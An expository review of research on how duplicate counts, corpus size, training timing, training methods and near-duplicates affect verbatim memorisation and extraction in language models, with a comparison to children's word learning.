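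Only a small part of GPT-Neo's success at completing passages can be explained by the passages being easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues gave the same beginnings to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences correctly, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Its correct completions were mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases. Predictability perhaps explains less than 6 points of the 40%, since GPT-2's own training text may have included some of these passages. The comparison of old and new Wikipedia passages by Cooper and colleagues, described earlier, is a cleaner version of the same check and showed an even clearer difference.

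The 40% is higher than the share of the whole Pile that the model can reproduce, because heavily copied text made up far more of the sample than of the Pile. When Carlini and colleagues drew sequences at random and gave the models very long beginnings, the largest model completed 7% of the sequences and GPT-2 completed 2%. They concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable.

In the same study's replications with other models, the number of copies had a less regular effect. T5, a family of models that learn to fill in tokens deleted from a text, reproduced more of the sequences with 138 to 158 copies (at least 6.2%) than of those with 159 to 196 copies (at most 5.1%), and chance could not explain the difference. The sequences in the band with fewer copies consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. T5 also reproduced much less overall. At 100 copies, a T5 model with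 3 billion weights restored the missing tokens in 3.5% of sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6%. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that the number of copies is a poor guide to reproduction unless one knows how the developer trained the model.

### An S-shaped curve

The two 2022 results can look contradictory, since one has each extra copy counting for more and the other has it counting for less. Both patterns can occur in different parts of one S-shaped curve:

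*p*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + (*d*₀/*d*)^*a*)

Here *p* is the probability of reproducing a passage, *d*₀ is the number of copies at which that probability is 50%, and *a* controls how steep the curve is. When *d* is much smaller than *d*₀, the formula is nearly the same as (*d*/*d*₀)^*a*, which is a power law like the one above. With *d*₀ = 100 and *a* = 3, it gives these values:

| Copies | Probability of reproduction |
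|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The probability of reproduction rises a thousandfold between 1 copy and 10 but is still tiny. It rises by 39 percentage points from 50 copies to 100 and by another 39 from 100 to 200, which is consistent with a linear relationship to the logarithm of the number of copies. Above 200 copies, the curve levels off because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

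This is an illustration, not a fit to anyone's data. Kandpal and colleagues counted appearances in unprompted output, whereas Carlini and colleagues counted how many passages a model could complete. A single curve with these settings also rises too abruptly to match Carlini and colleagues' results. Nearly all of its rise occurs between 25 and 400 copies, while their line climbs steadily over a much wider range. A smaller *a* would make the curve rise more gradually, but then ten times as many copies would no longer produce a thousandfold increase in reproduction at the low end.

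The mismatch disappears if each passage has its own steep curve with its own midpoint, *d*₀, and these midpoints are spread over a wide range. As the number of copies rises, more passages pass their midpoints, so the share of passages reproduced grows gradually even though each one goes from unlikely to likely quite suddenly. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such differences. It found that, in small models, the number of presentations needed to memorise a sequence varied with the sequence.

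### Average risk and individual risk

If passages differ in this way, the average for a given number of copies can be badly wrong for any one passage. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half the passages in a group need 10 copies before the model reproduces them and the other half need 1,000. At 100 copies, the model reproduces every passage in the first half and none in the second. The average is 50%, though no passage has a 50% risk. A group in which every passage has a 50% chance would give the same average, so we cannot distinguish the two groups by their averages.

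Carlini and colleagues' figures are averages of this kind. Their test gives a yes-or-no result for each passage, so an extractable share of 50% at some count means that a passage picked at random from that band has an even chance of being extractable. Someone interested in a particular passage learns more by testing it.

Such differences are large among books. Cooper and colleagues examined four from Books3, a collection that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Besides the 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* mentioned earlier, they found evidence that the 70B model had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of the novel *Killer Instinct*. Yet *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports fairly low average extraction rates for all 13 models tested on 40,000 passages drawn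 at random from Books3. A model can have a low average rate and still reproduce a few books almost completely. Lemley and Cooper similarly note that published estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences are averages for particular models, datasets and extraction procedures.

### Controlled repetition

Both 2022 curves come from text whose number of copies the researchers did not control. Text that people have copied hundreds of times, much of it licences and templates, differs in other ways from text that occurs once. Kandpal and colleagues compared models trained with and without duplicates and found that removing duplicates greatly reduced copying, but their comparison does not show how reproduction changes from one count to the next. Since 2025, several groups have measured this by inserting passages into a corpus a fixed number of times and training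 models on it from scratch.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned texts to be inserted into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups must come from the number of copies and not the kind of text. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage detectably lowered the model's loss on it, but exact reproduction only became noticeable at 16 copies. A smaller model needed more copies. Passages from popular and unpopular books gave almost the same results when inserted the same number of times, which suggests that a book's fame matters mostly because famous books have more copies in the training data.

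Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested much longer continuations in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. For each number of presentations from 1 to 128, they took 500 passages of about 8,000 tokens from Project Gutenberg's public-domain books. Training made a single pass over the corpus, so the number of presentations equaled the number of copies. After training, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage. The table shows the longest continuation that the 8-billion-weight model reproduced without error, and for how many passages it did so.

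| Presentations | Longest exact continuation (tokens) | Passages, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 2 |
| 16 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 46 |
| 64 | 8,000 | 131 |
| 128 | 8,000 | 248 |

With fewer than 8 presentations, the model did not reproduce even 50 tokens of any passage. The last three rows, which are for the same length, correspond to 9% of the passages at 32 presentations, 26% at 64 and 50% at 128. The share nearly triples with the first doubling of presentations and nearly doubles with the second, as it would in the lower half of an S-shaped curve, though three points are too few to establish the shape.

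The last row is also a real example of an average that describes no passage in the group. Of 500 passages from the same kind of source, each presented 128 times, the model reproduced 248 perfectly for 8,000 tokens and made at least one error in each of the other 252. An exact match over 8,000 tokens is a very strict test, so some of the 252 may have failed by only a token or two.

Larger models needed fewer presentations to recall a text. By a looser measure of overlap, substantial recall began at about 64 presentations in a model with 1 billion weights, 32 in one with 3 billion and 16 in the one with 8 billion. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-weight model might need only two or three, but that is a guess from three model sizes. The size of the corpus also affects memorisation. All three models trained on 83 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion, so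 these thresholds can't be assumed to hold for commercial models.

### The effect of the training method

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) ran the closest test of the log-linear trend in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*. They divided 33,720 Gutenberg excerpts of 4,096 tokens into 12 groups and showed each group to a 3-billion-weight model between 1 and 128 times, among about 100 billion tokens of other training text. To keep the groups comparable, they first trained a model on web text alone, removed excerpts that it seemed to have already learned, and balanced the groups so that they were equally hard for it to predict. They also removed near-identical excerpts.

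They then trained two versions of the 3-billion-weight model. One learned in the usual way, predicting each token from the text before it. The other learned by fill-in-the-middle training, which prepares a model to complete a gap in a document, for example in computer code. A program cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, so the model learns to predict the middle from the text on both sides. The cutting points differed for each repetition of an excerpt.

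Von Arx and Dieudonné tested ten stretches from each excerpt. They gave the model 100 tokens and counted a stretch as extractable if the model assigned the exact next 32 tokens a probability of at least 0.1%. With ordinary training, each extra presentation increased extraction by less, which agrees with Carlini and colleagues' logarithmic trend. With fill-in-the-middle training, extraction started more slowly but rose roughly linearly with the number of presentations, and by 128 presentations it had overtaken ordinary training. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that ordinary training strengthens the same left-to-right sequence every time, while the changing cuts in fill-in-the-middle training spread the learning over many partial versions.

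The logarithmic trend has held up in a controlled experiment, but only for one way of training. Extraction was also rare. Across all groups, about 1.0% of the 337,200 stretches were extractable after ordinary training and 0.7% after fill-in-the-middle training.

Individual passages again varied widely. After 128 presentations, the ordinary model gave one 32-token continuation a probability of 71% and another only 0.02%, a difference of more than 3,000 times. The fill-in-the-middle model gave that second continuation 20%, which shows that a different training method can change which passages are at risk. Von Arx and Dieudonné picked these examples to show contrasts, so we can't infer from them how common such gaps are.

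A passage's position in its document also matters. In the same experiment, the models recalled the openings of excerpts much better than stretches from further in. Xu and colleagues found a more extreme effect when they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated passage with varying, unrelated text. They scored the model's output by how much of the true continuation it contained in the right order, a measure on which unrelated texts score about 0.18. After 128 presentations, the 8-billion-weight model scored 0.97 on the unaltered passages and 0.18 on the second halves of the altered ones. Its predictions of the second halves had still improved greatly with repetition, so it had learned something from the copies even though it could not reproduce that text verbatim.

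Developers can also keep reproduction from rising with the number of copies. Goldfish loss is a training method that skips a small share of the tokens, so that the model never learns to predict them from the exact words before them. Xu and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-weight model, skipping 2% of tokens. The model's overlap scores stayed below 0.4 even after 128 presentations, while the ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, that were also trained with Goldfish loss. Neither showed verbatim recall of inserted Gutenberg passages at any number of copies up to 128. Their training corpus was also far larger than Xu and colleagues', which may have helped.

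No recent curve for unprompted generation is as detailed as Kandpal and colleagues', but newer models still seem more likely to reproduce text that has many copies. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models, the largest with 32 billion weights, against their complete training corpora. With no prompt or only one common word, the models usually reproduced at least as much training text as when they were given the beginnings of training documents. Most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates. They reproduced much less when the prompt was an ordinary sentence.

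### Models with unpublished training data

Plotting any of these curves requires counting copies in the training corpus, which only someone with access to it can do. Barmina and colleagues note that this rules out most models whose weights are public, because their developers have not released the full training data. An outsider can download such a model and calculate the probability that it will reproduce a given passage, but cannot tell whether a low probability is due to few copies, a large corpus or a training method such as Goldfish loss.

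Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with OPT, a family of models that Meta trained on a deduplicated corpus. That corpus overlapped with the Pile but also differed from it. The OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Careful deduplication or the other differences between the two corpora could explain this, but without OPT's training data, they could not determine which.

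Using counts from a public corpus to estimate the number of copies in a private one does not work well either. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted copies of 747 sentences from six classic novels in two corpora, the Pile and the main corpus of the OLMo 2 models. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15, where 1 would mean that the sentences ranked in the same order in both. A sentence from *Moby Dick* had about 100 copies in the OLMo corpus and about 10 in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories had 5 in the OLMo corpus and 14 in the Pile.

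Even a count from the right corpus is a minimum. The index that Nik Khah used misses any copy with a different quotation mark or line break, and it does not cover the text OLMo 2's developers added in a final stage of training. Exact counts also become less useful as passages get longer. A 140-word paragraph from one of these novels typically had a count of zero, although both corpora contain many copies of the book.

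## Whether frequent items are learned earlier, and whether they last

A duplicate count is a total for a whole training run, so it does not show when the model learned a passage or whether the model later forgot it. The claim that frequent items are learned earlier is about timing, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on children's first words.

### Children's first words

Most of the evidence comes from parents, who go through a checklist of several hundred words and mark the ones their child understands or says. A word's age of acquisition is usually the age at which half of children say it. To estimate how often children hear the word, researchers count it in CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations with children.

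Goodman, Dale and Li (2008), in *Does frequency count?*, combined these two sources for 562 words. Children started saying the more frequent words later when all the words were compared, but earlier within a word class, such as nouns.

Both results can be true because word classes differ in difficulty as well as frequency. Adults say "if" far more often than "duck", but a child can learn "duck", unlike "if", from a picture book. Comparing these two words makes frequency seem to hinder learning. Comparing "duck" with a rarer animal name, such as "moose", is a fairer test. *It's All in the Interaction* gives a similar reason why the simple correlation between frequency and age of learning is often weak or absent. Frequent words tend to be harder to picture, and children learn easily pictured words earlier.

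*Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages* (Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues, 2019) separated frequency from other properties of words on a much larger scale, using parents' reports on more than 32,000 children learning ten languages. Frequency had the largest effect on average when the other properties were held constant. If one word was a standard deviation more frequent than another, on a logarithmic scale, the odds that a child knew it at a given age were about 26% higher. For concreteness, the figure was about 20%. In an analysis of only the words children said, a word's length mattered more than its frequency.

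The effect of frequency was larger for nouns (43%) and for verbs, adjectives and adverbs (51%). By contrast, children learned function words such as "the" and "if" earlier mainly when the words were short and appeared in short sentences. All these estimates may understate the effect, because the transcripts and checklists came from different children, and what one child hears can differ a lot from the average. *Quantifying the roles of visual, linguistic, and visual-linguistic complexity*, a study of nouns and verbs, also found that frequency reliably predicted earlier learning.

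### The order in which models learn words

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, applied the same approach to four small language models, the largest with 109 million weights. At about 200 points during training, they tested how well each model predicted 611 words from the parents' checklist. They measured surprisal, −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives a word where it occurs, and averaged it over up to 512 occurrences of each word in text the model had not trained on. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached for that word.

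Frequency alone explained between 91% and 94% of the variation in when the models learned the words, but only 1% in children. The 1% does not mean that frequency hardly matters to children, because the calculation pools all word classes and so has the problem that Goodman and colleagues identified. But Chang and Bergen pooled the classes for the models too, and frequency still explained over 90% of the variation.

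The first words that the models learned included "a", "and" and "the", and the last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra". Children's first words included "baby", "ball" and "woof", and their last included "if", "which" and "would". "Yum" was among the first words that children learned and among the last that the models learned. Children also learned concrete words earlier, as expected, since they can see and touch things like balls. The models learned only from text, and concreteness had no significant effect on when they learned a word.

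Frequency probably dominates in models because of how their training begins. Chang and Bergen found that the predictions of all four models first approached the raw frequencies of words, regardless of context. The predictions then approached those expected from the neighbouring word alone, and later reflected more of the sentence. Early in training, a model gives a common word a high probability everywhere, including where the word belongs. Its predictions of a rare word like "lollipop" can become worse than random guessing.

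This early stage also reveals a weakness in the measure. A model that gave "the" a high probability at every position would score well on "the" even if it had not learned where the word fits. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore tried nine measures, some of which also tested the model in places where the word does not belong. Several of these followed frequency less closely than Chang and Bergen's measure, but none gave an order of learning that correlated strongly with children's.

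*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that the order in which the models learned words did not help predict the order in which children learn them, once frequency, concreteness and word class were taken into account. A separate analysis used models trained on the language that individual children had heard. These models helped slightly in identifying which words a child could say, but word frequency alone helped slightly more.

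Children and models therefore both tend to learn frequent words earlier, but the tendency is much stronger in models. Children also have other sources of information about words, which often favour rare words over common ones.

### Memorising whole sequences

The order in which models learn words is only indirect evidence about verbatim memory, because predicting where "giraffe" will appear is different from reproducing a passage. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* reports more direct experiments. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained models on 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Because the bits are random, a model can reliably complete a sequence only if it has memorised it.

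The sequences appeared in training according to Zipf's law, with the *k*-th most common sequence appearing in proportion to 1/*k*. The most common one made up about one in 12 presentations, and the thousandth about one in 12,000. A sequence counted as memorised when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, going through them one at a time. That is close to the best possible score for most sequences, since a model needs about 17 bits to tell 100,000 sequences apart and has to guess until then.

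Common sequences reached the threshold earlier in training, as the claim about frequent items predicts. But they also needed more presentations to get there. In models with 12 layers, the number of presentations needed, *n*, fell with rank:

*n* ∝ *k*^−0.7

The sequence at rank 1,000 therefore needed about 126 times (1,000^0.7) fewer presentations than the one at rank 1. But it was presented 1,000 times less often, so the model took about 8 times (1,000/126) as long to memorise it. The table gives the same calculation for other ranks, relative to rank 1. The last column shows how long memorisation would have taken if every sequence had needed the same number of presentations.

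| Rank | Presentations needed | Training time needed | Training time with equal presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 1/25 | 4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1/126 | 8 | 1,000 |

These figures follow the fitted curve, which holds up to higher ranks in larger models. In smaller models, the number of presentations stops falling at a lower rank.

All the sequences are random, so the rare ones are no simpler than the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference by timing. The model gets better at memorising as training goes on, an effect they call meta-memorization. The most common sequence gets many of its presentations while the model is still bad at memorising, whereas the thousandth most common gets most of its presentations later, when each one has more effect.

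They express this as a rate, the number of bits the model stores each time it sees a sequence. If the rate grows with training time as *t*^*β*, the model must store about 126 times as much per presentation of a sequence that takes 8 times as long to memorise. Then 8^*β* is about 126, so *β* is about 2.3 and the rate increases about fivefold each time the training time doubles.

To test the explanation, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 training steps. Accuracy fell to chance, because the old sequences could not help predict the new ones. It then rose much faster than it had at the start of training. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

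By the end of training on the new set, the one-layer models had forgotten the old one. In these models, attention heads gather information from earlier positions in a sequence, and feed-forward blocks turn that information into a prediction. To find out which parts had changed, Nguyen and colleagues restored the feed-forward weights saved just before the switch and kept the newer attention weights. Accuracy on the old sequences rose above chance again. They conclude that the attention heads learn a general way of telling sequences apart, which remains useful for any new set, while the feed-forward blocks store the particular sequences, which new training overwrites.

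The exponents may not carry over to commercial models. Nguyen and colleagues say that their estimates may depend on the threshold, sequence length and training details. Ordinary text also has grammar and meaning, which a model has to learn while memorising, and the researchers do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the effect. Real corpora also contain much text that occurs only once, whereas in the 12-layer experiments even the rarest of the 100,000 sequences would have been presented about 42 times on average.

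Children seem to speed up in a similar way. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that the number of times children need to hear a word before they say it drops exponentially as they get older. Without this acceleration, the researchers' statistical model predicted that children would learn many early words only in adolescence. The researchers found no such acceleration in language models. This does not contradict the Princeton result, because learning to use a word in many contexts is a different task from memorising one fixed string. But it means we can't assume language models speed up at everything they learn.

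### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues used ordinary text and much larger models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model and corpus size, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text with other texts inserted. The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, chat logs, short biographies and questions from standard tests of language models. They set the number of copies of each inserted text at random, up to 256.

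To make sure these numbers were the true duplicate counts, they first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the texts they planned to insert. They also inserted each copy whole, between two existing documents. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, so they had little effect on the rest of what the models learned.

Both corpora contained the same number of copies of each inserted text. The 8-billion-weight model trained on the larger corpus showed weaker memorisation on nearly all the tests. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and they conclude that memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus.

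For a text with 16 copies, the relative frequencies are:

- 16 / 100 billion = 0.16 copies per billion tokens in the smaller corpus;
- 16 / 500 billion = 0.032 copies per billion tokens in the larger one.

The comparison at equal counts shows that a text needs more copies in a larger corpus to be memorised as well, but not whether the number of copies must grow in proportion to the corpus. If relative frequency alone decided the outcome, a text would need 80 copies in the larger corpus to match one with 16 copies in the smaller, which is a fifth of the size. Hubble had no group with 80 copies, and two corpus sizes are too few to find the exact relationship.

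Relative frequency also cannot be the only factor, because the smaller Hubble model needed more copies than the larger one even when both trained on the same corpus.

Dilution may work partly by putting more training between copies, which gives the model more time to forget each one. Training took 48,000 weight updates on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger one. If 16 copies were spread evenly, a new copy would appear about every 3,000 updates in the smaller corpus and every 15,000 in the larger one.

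### Copies early and late in training

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing more directly with six further models, each with 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The inserted texts appeared only in the first or the second half of training for two models, and only in one of the four quarters for the other four. The number of copies and the size of the corpus stayed the same, so the relative frequency did too.

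When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the tests detected no memorisation of the texts in the finished model. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model that saw the copies spread throughout training, and more of the text was extractable. Wei and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by More, Ganesh and Farnadi, who found that models were more likely to reveal text seen at the end of training.

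The density of the copies cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in the first quarter of the run as in the last. In both, the copies were four times as dense as when Wei and colleagues spread them over the whole run.

Forgetting explains at least part of it. Wei and colleagues saved a version of each model every 2,000 updates and tested these versions on texts with 256 copies. One test measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia passages, and another checked whether it preferred the sentence it had seen to a paraphrase. In all four quarter runs, performance rose while the copies were appearing, peaked once the last had appeared, and then declined for the rest of training. So even 256 copies did not create a permanent memory, and the decline appeared on tests much easier than reproducing a passage word for word.

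The model may also have become better at memorising by the last quarter, as the models trained on random sequences did. The Hubble results do not separate this from forgetting. A third possible explanation is that the updates shrank to a tenth of their peak setting during training. Text from the last quarter was therefore followed by smaller updates as well as less training, and smaller updates would have disturbed it less. All six models were small by current standards, and larger models might forget at a different rate.

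Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive data early in training and dilute it in a larger corpus. The advice about order helps only with material that a developer can identify but still wants to use. It also protects only the finished model. A version saved just after the last copy of a sensitive text appears in training would have memorised that text better, so a developer who publishes intermediate versions could still expose it.

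Developers often shuffle their documents, so each copy of a passage appears at a random point in training. This makes little difference for passages with many copies. The probability that all 16 copies of a passage fall in the first quarter of training is (1/4)^16, or about one in four billion, compared with 1 in 16 for a passage with two copies and 1 in 4 for a passage with one. Timing therefore varies most by chance for passages with the fewest copies, which are also the least likely to be memorised.

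The timing experiments are the clearest evidence that the duplicate count is not enough to predict reproduction. The same text, with the same number of copies in a corpus of the same size, can be extractable from one finished model and forgotten by another. Dividing the count by corpus size does not help, because the result is the same for both models.

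## What counts as a copy

Every duplicate count depends on a rule for deciding when two pieces of text are the same. In the earlier example, programmers pasted a software licence at the top of 100,000 code files. In real files, such licences often name different years and copyright holders. A count of exact matches might show thousands of separate licences with a few dozen copies each, while a count that ignores names and dates would show one licence with 100,000 copies. Testers also need such a rule for a model's output, to decide whether a licence with the wrong year is a reproduction.

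### Near-duplicates in the corpus

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether a model memorises a passage better when its training data also contains near-duplicates of that passage. They wanted to help authors find out whether a company has trained a model on their work. An author can hide an invented sequence in a text many times, as a "copyright trap", and later check whether a model was trained on it. Developers who remove repeated text would also remove the trap, so the researchers varied each repetition slightly.

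The researchers generated 100 sequences of 100 tokens. For each sequence, they inserted the original and nine altered copies, each with some tokens replaced, into a public-domain book. They then trained an existing model with 1.3 billion weights on the books in a single pass. To measure memory, they used membership inference, comparing the model's loss on the originals with its loss on 100 similar sequences it had never seen. The detection score is the probability that this test ranks a random trained sequence above a random new one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

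| Versions in the training text | Detection score | Longest stretch shared by two versions (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 | 100 |
| Original and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 | 61 |
| Original and nine with 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 | 42 |
| Original and nine with 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 | 26 |
| Original and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 | 14 |
| Original only | 0.59 | – |

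An exact-match count is 1 for every row except the first, yet the scores in those rows range from 0.59 to 0.87.

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later study by the same team, measured what fraction of an exact copy each near-duplicate counts as, a quantity it calls *ρ*. In four small models from different developers, a near-duplicate with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had a *ρ* of about 0.60 to 0.65, so two of them had more effect than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, *ρ* was still between 0.13 and 0.19. Near-duplicates added about as much to approximate extraction as to detection, although the two measures are not always correlated.

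Wording mattered much more than meaning. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o had a *ρ* of 0.34, and those by a smaller Llama model had only 0.13. The paraphrases with a higher *ρ* also shared more of the original's wording. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones damages the meaning, but it gave a *ρ* of 0.43, higher than either set of paraphrases. Order also mattered, as reversing the order of a tenth of the token pairs reduced *ρ* to about 0.53, while inserting one random token after every 20 left it at 0.83.

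These values describe a whole passage, but a near-duplicate can presumably help only with the parts it shares. Shilov and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia articles on French communes (municipalities), which follow almost the same template but differ in the name and a few details. Many such articles should help a model reproduce the template, but not the details of any one commune.

### Near-duplicates and the count curves

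Carlini and colleagues' curve, described earlier, is based on counts of exact copies in the Pile, which leave out near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues took 2,000 sequences of 100 tokens, each with between 32 and 1,024 exact copies, from a version of the Pile. Almost 30% had at least one near-duplicate that differed in four tokens or fewer, and for 10% the near-duplicates outnumbered the exact copies. The true numbers are probably higher, because they searched only sequences that themselves occurred at least twice.

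The 2026 study found even more near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. The researchers chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, scanned 5% of the corpus for near-duplicates and extrapolated to the whole. The average sequence had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits, and over 20,000 within 50.

One way to include these versions is an effective count:

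effective count = number of exact copies + sum of *ρ* over the near-duplicates

In the experiments, *ρ* was between 0.6 and 1.0 for near-duplicates with up to 14 edits. The 4,000 near-duplicates would then add 2,400 to 4,000 to the effective count, raising it from 1,000 to between 3,400 and 5,000. This assumes that the contributions keep adding up even with thousands of near-duplicates. The researchers also deliberately chose heavily copied sequences and do not expect a random sequence to have many near-duplicates.

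Shilov and colleagues argue that studies of naturally occurring copies may overestimate the effect of exact copies, since near-duplicates did some of the work. The size of this error depends on how the near-duplicates are distributed. If the effective count were always three times the exact count, Carlini and colleagues' straight line would only shift sideways:

*A* + *B* × log₁₀(3*d*) = (*A* + *B* × log₁₀ 3) + *B* × log₁₀ *d*

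The slope, *B*, would stay the same if near-duplicates were proportional to exact copies. It would be too steep if heavily copied passages had proportionally more near-duplicates, and too shallow if they had proportionally fewer. The number of near-duplicates varied widely between passages in the Pile, which could also help explain why passages with the same number of exact copies differ so much in how easily a model reproduces them. Experiments that insert a set number of copies, such as those by Wei and colleagues, largely avoid the problem.

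### Passages that seem to need only one presentation

Near-duplicates matter most for claims that a model memorised something from a single presentation, because one missed copy doubles the count. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined such claims using Pythia 6.9B, a model whose training data is public. Of the sampled sequences that it had memorised, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. The researchers read through the remaining 6% and sorted them into four types:

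- 54% followed a template, and the prompt usually supplied the parts that vary;
- 21% were variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording;
- 17% continued an obvious pattern, such as a number sequence or a repetition;
- 8% combined common patterns according to a rule that the prompt made clear.

Only the second type consists of copies that an exact count missed. The other types are mostly text that a model can work out from the prompt. In some cases, a version of the model saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it.

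A rare passage that a model has memorised may be hard to find by searching, so Huang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They took partly trained Pythia models and inserted a passage into the next batch, the group of training examples that a model processes before each update of its weights. The passages came from web pages published after the Pile was collected. Training then continued for 200 updates, and every 10 updates they prompted the model with many parts of the passage and recorded the longest stretch it continued correctly.

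The 6.9-billion-weight model reproduced at most about 12 tokens, when trained with batches of 128 examples. When the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens before inserting it, the model reproduced about 5. Larger batches reduced memorisation, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues conclude that models of up to this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence after seeing it once.

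Twelve tokens is far short of the 50 in the standard extraction test, but longer than some phone numbers. The result for shuffled text is probably a better guide to how well a model retains phone numbers, since neither has a predictable order. Larger models might also retain more. The models trained on random bits, described earlier, eventually memorised some sequences after one presentation, so language models could in principle do the same.

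### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, take single-presentation memory more seriously. They sorted passages that Pythia models had memorised into three classes, with names taken from everyday descriptions of human memory:

- Recitation is the reproduction of a passage with at least 6 copies in the corpus, as when a person recites a quotation after hearing it many times.
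- Reconstruction is the completion of a repeating or counting pattern, as when a person remembers the general form and fills in the gaps.
- Recollection covers everything else, by analogy with a person who remembers an episode after living through it once.

Recitation was always the largest class, but recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorised passages in a model with 70 million weights to 11.34% in one with 12 billion. Its share also grew more than the others' during most of the larger model's training. A statistical model that treated the classes separately predicted memorisation better than one that pooled all passages.

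If larger models do memorise more passages from very few copies, a low duplicate count protects less against memorisation in those models. However, recollection covers whatever memorised text fits no other category, so it includes any passage whose near-duplicates went uncounted. Much of the recollected prose was legal or religious text, which people often copy in slightly different versions. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the small differences between translations or between numbered clauses.

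There is also some evidence against the idea that near-duplicates explain recollection. Among rare passages, those with more near-matches in the corpus were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less. But these matches were selected by comparing the beginnings of passages. Many passages with similar beginnings and different continuations would make it harder for a model to pick the right continuation, so this test does not rule out near-duplicates as an explanation.

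Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the three classes could be told apart by a model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. They expected different kinds of memory to leave different patterns in these weights, so they trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's class from them. The networks did worst on recollection, with an F1 score of 64.7%. This score combines the share of recollection passages the networks found with the share of their recollection labels that were correct.

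A simpler scheme worked much better. It divides passages into those the model did not memorise, those it could largely guess from the prompt, and those it recalled. Its worst class scored 89.0%. Three classes are easier to tell apart than the four in the first test, which also included non-memorised passages as a class. But after a correction for chance, the scores are still about 84% for the simpler scheme and 53% for the original.

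Dentan and colleagues' evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that memorisation from a few copies may be an illusion, because attention patterns do not show how many copies a model trained on. A model might reproduce a passage it saw once in the same way as one it saw 1,000 times, and the networks would then fail to separate the two even if the model had memorised both. The result does show that they could not detect recollection as a distinct mechanism, and it supports treating guessed passages separately.

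### Removing the copies

If copies cause memorisation, removing them should reduce it. Katherine Lee and colleagues trained several models with 1.5 billion weights on a collection of web text called C4. One used the ordinary text, and another used a version from which they had removed repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. The two best-known tests of deduplication both compare these models, so the tests are not independent.

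Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples without a prompt from each of two models, the first trained on the original C4 and the second on a deduplicated version. The first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character stretches of training text, and the second produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Carlini and colleagues instead gave the models the beginnings of passages. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the first model completed 3.6% and the second 1.2%.

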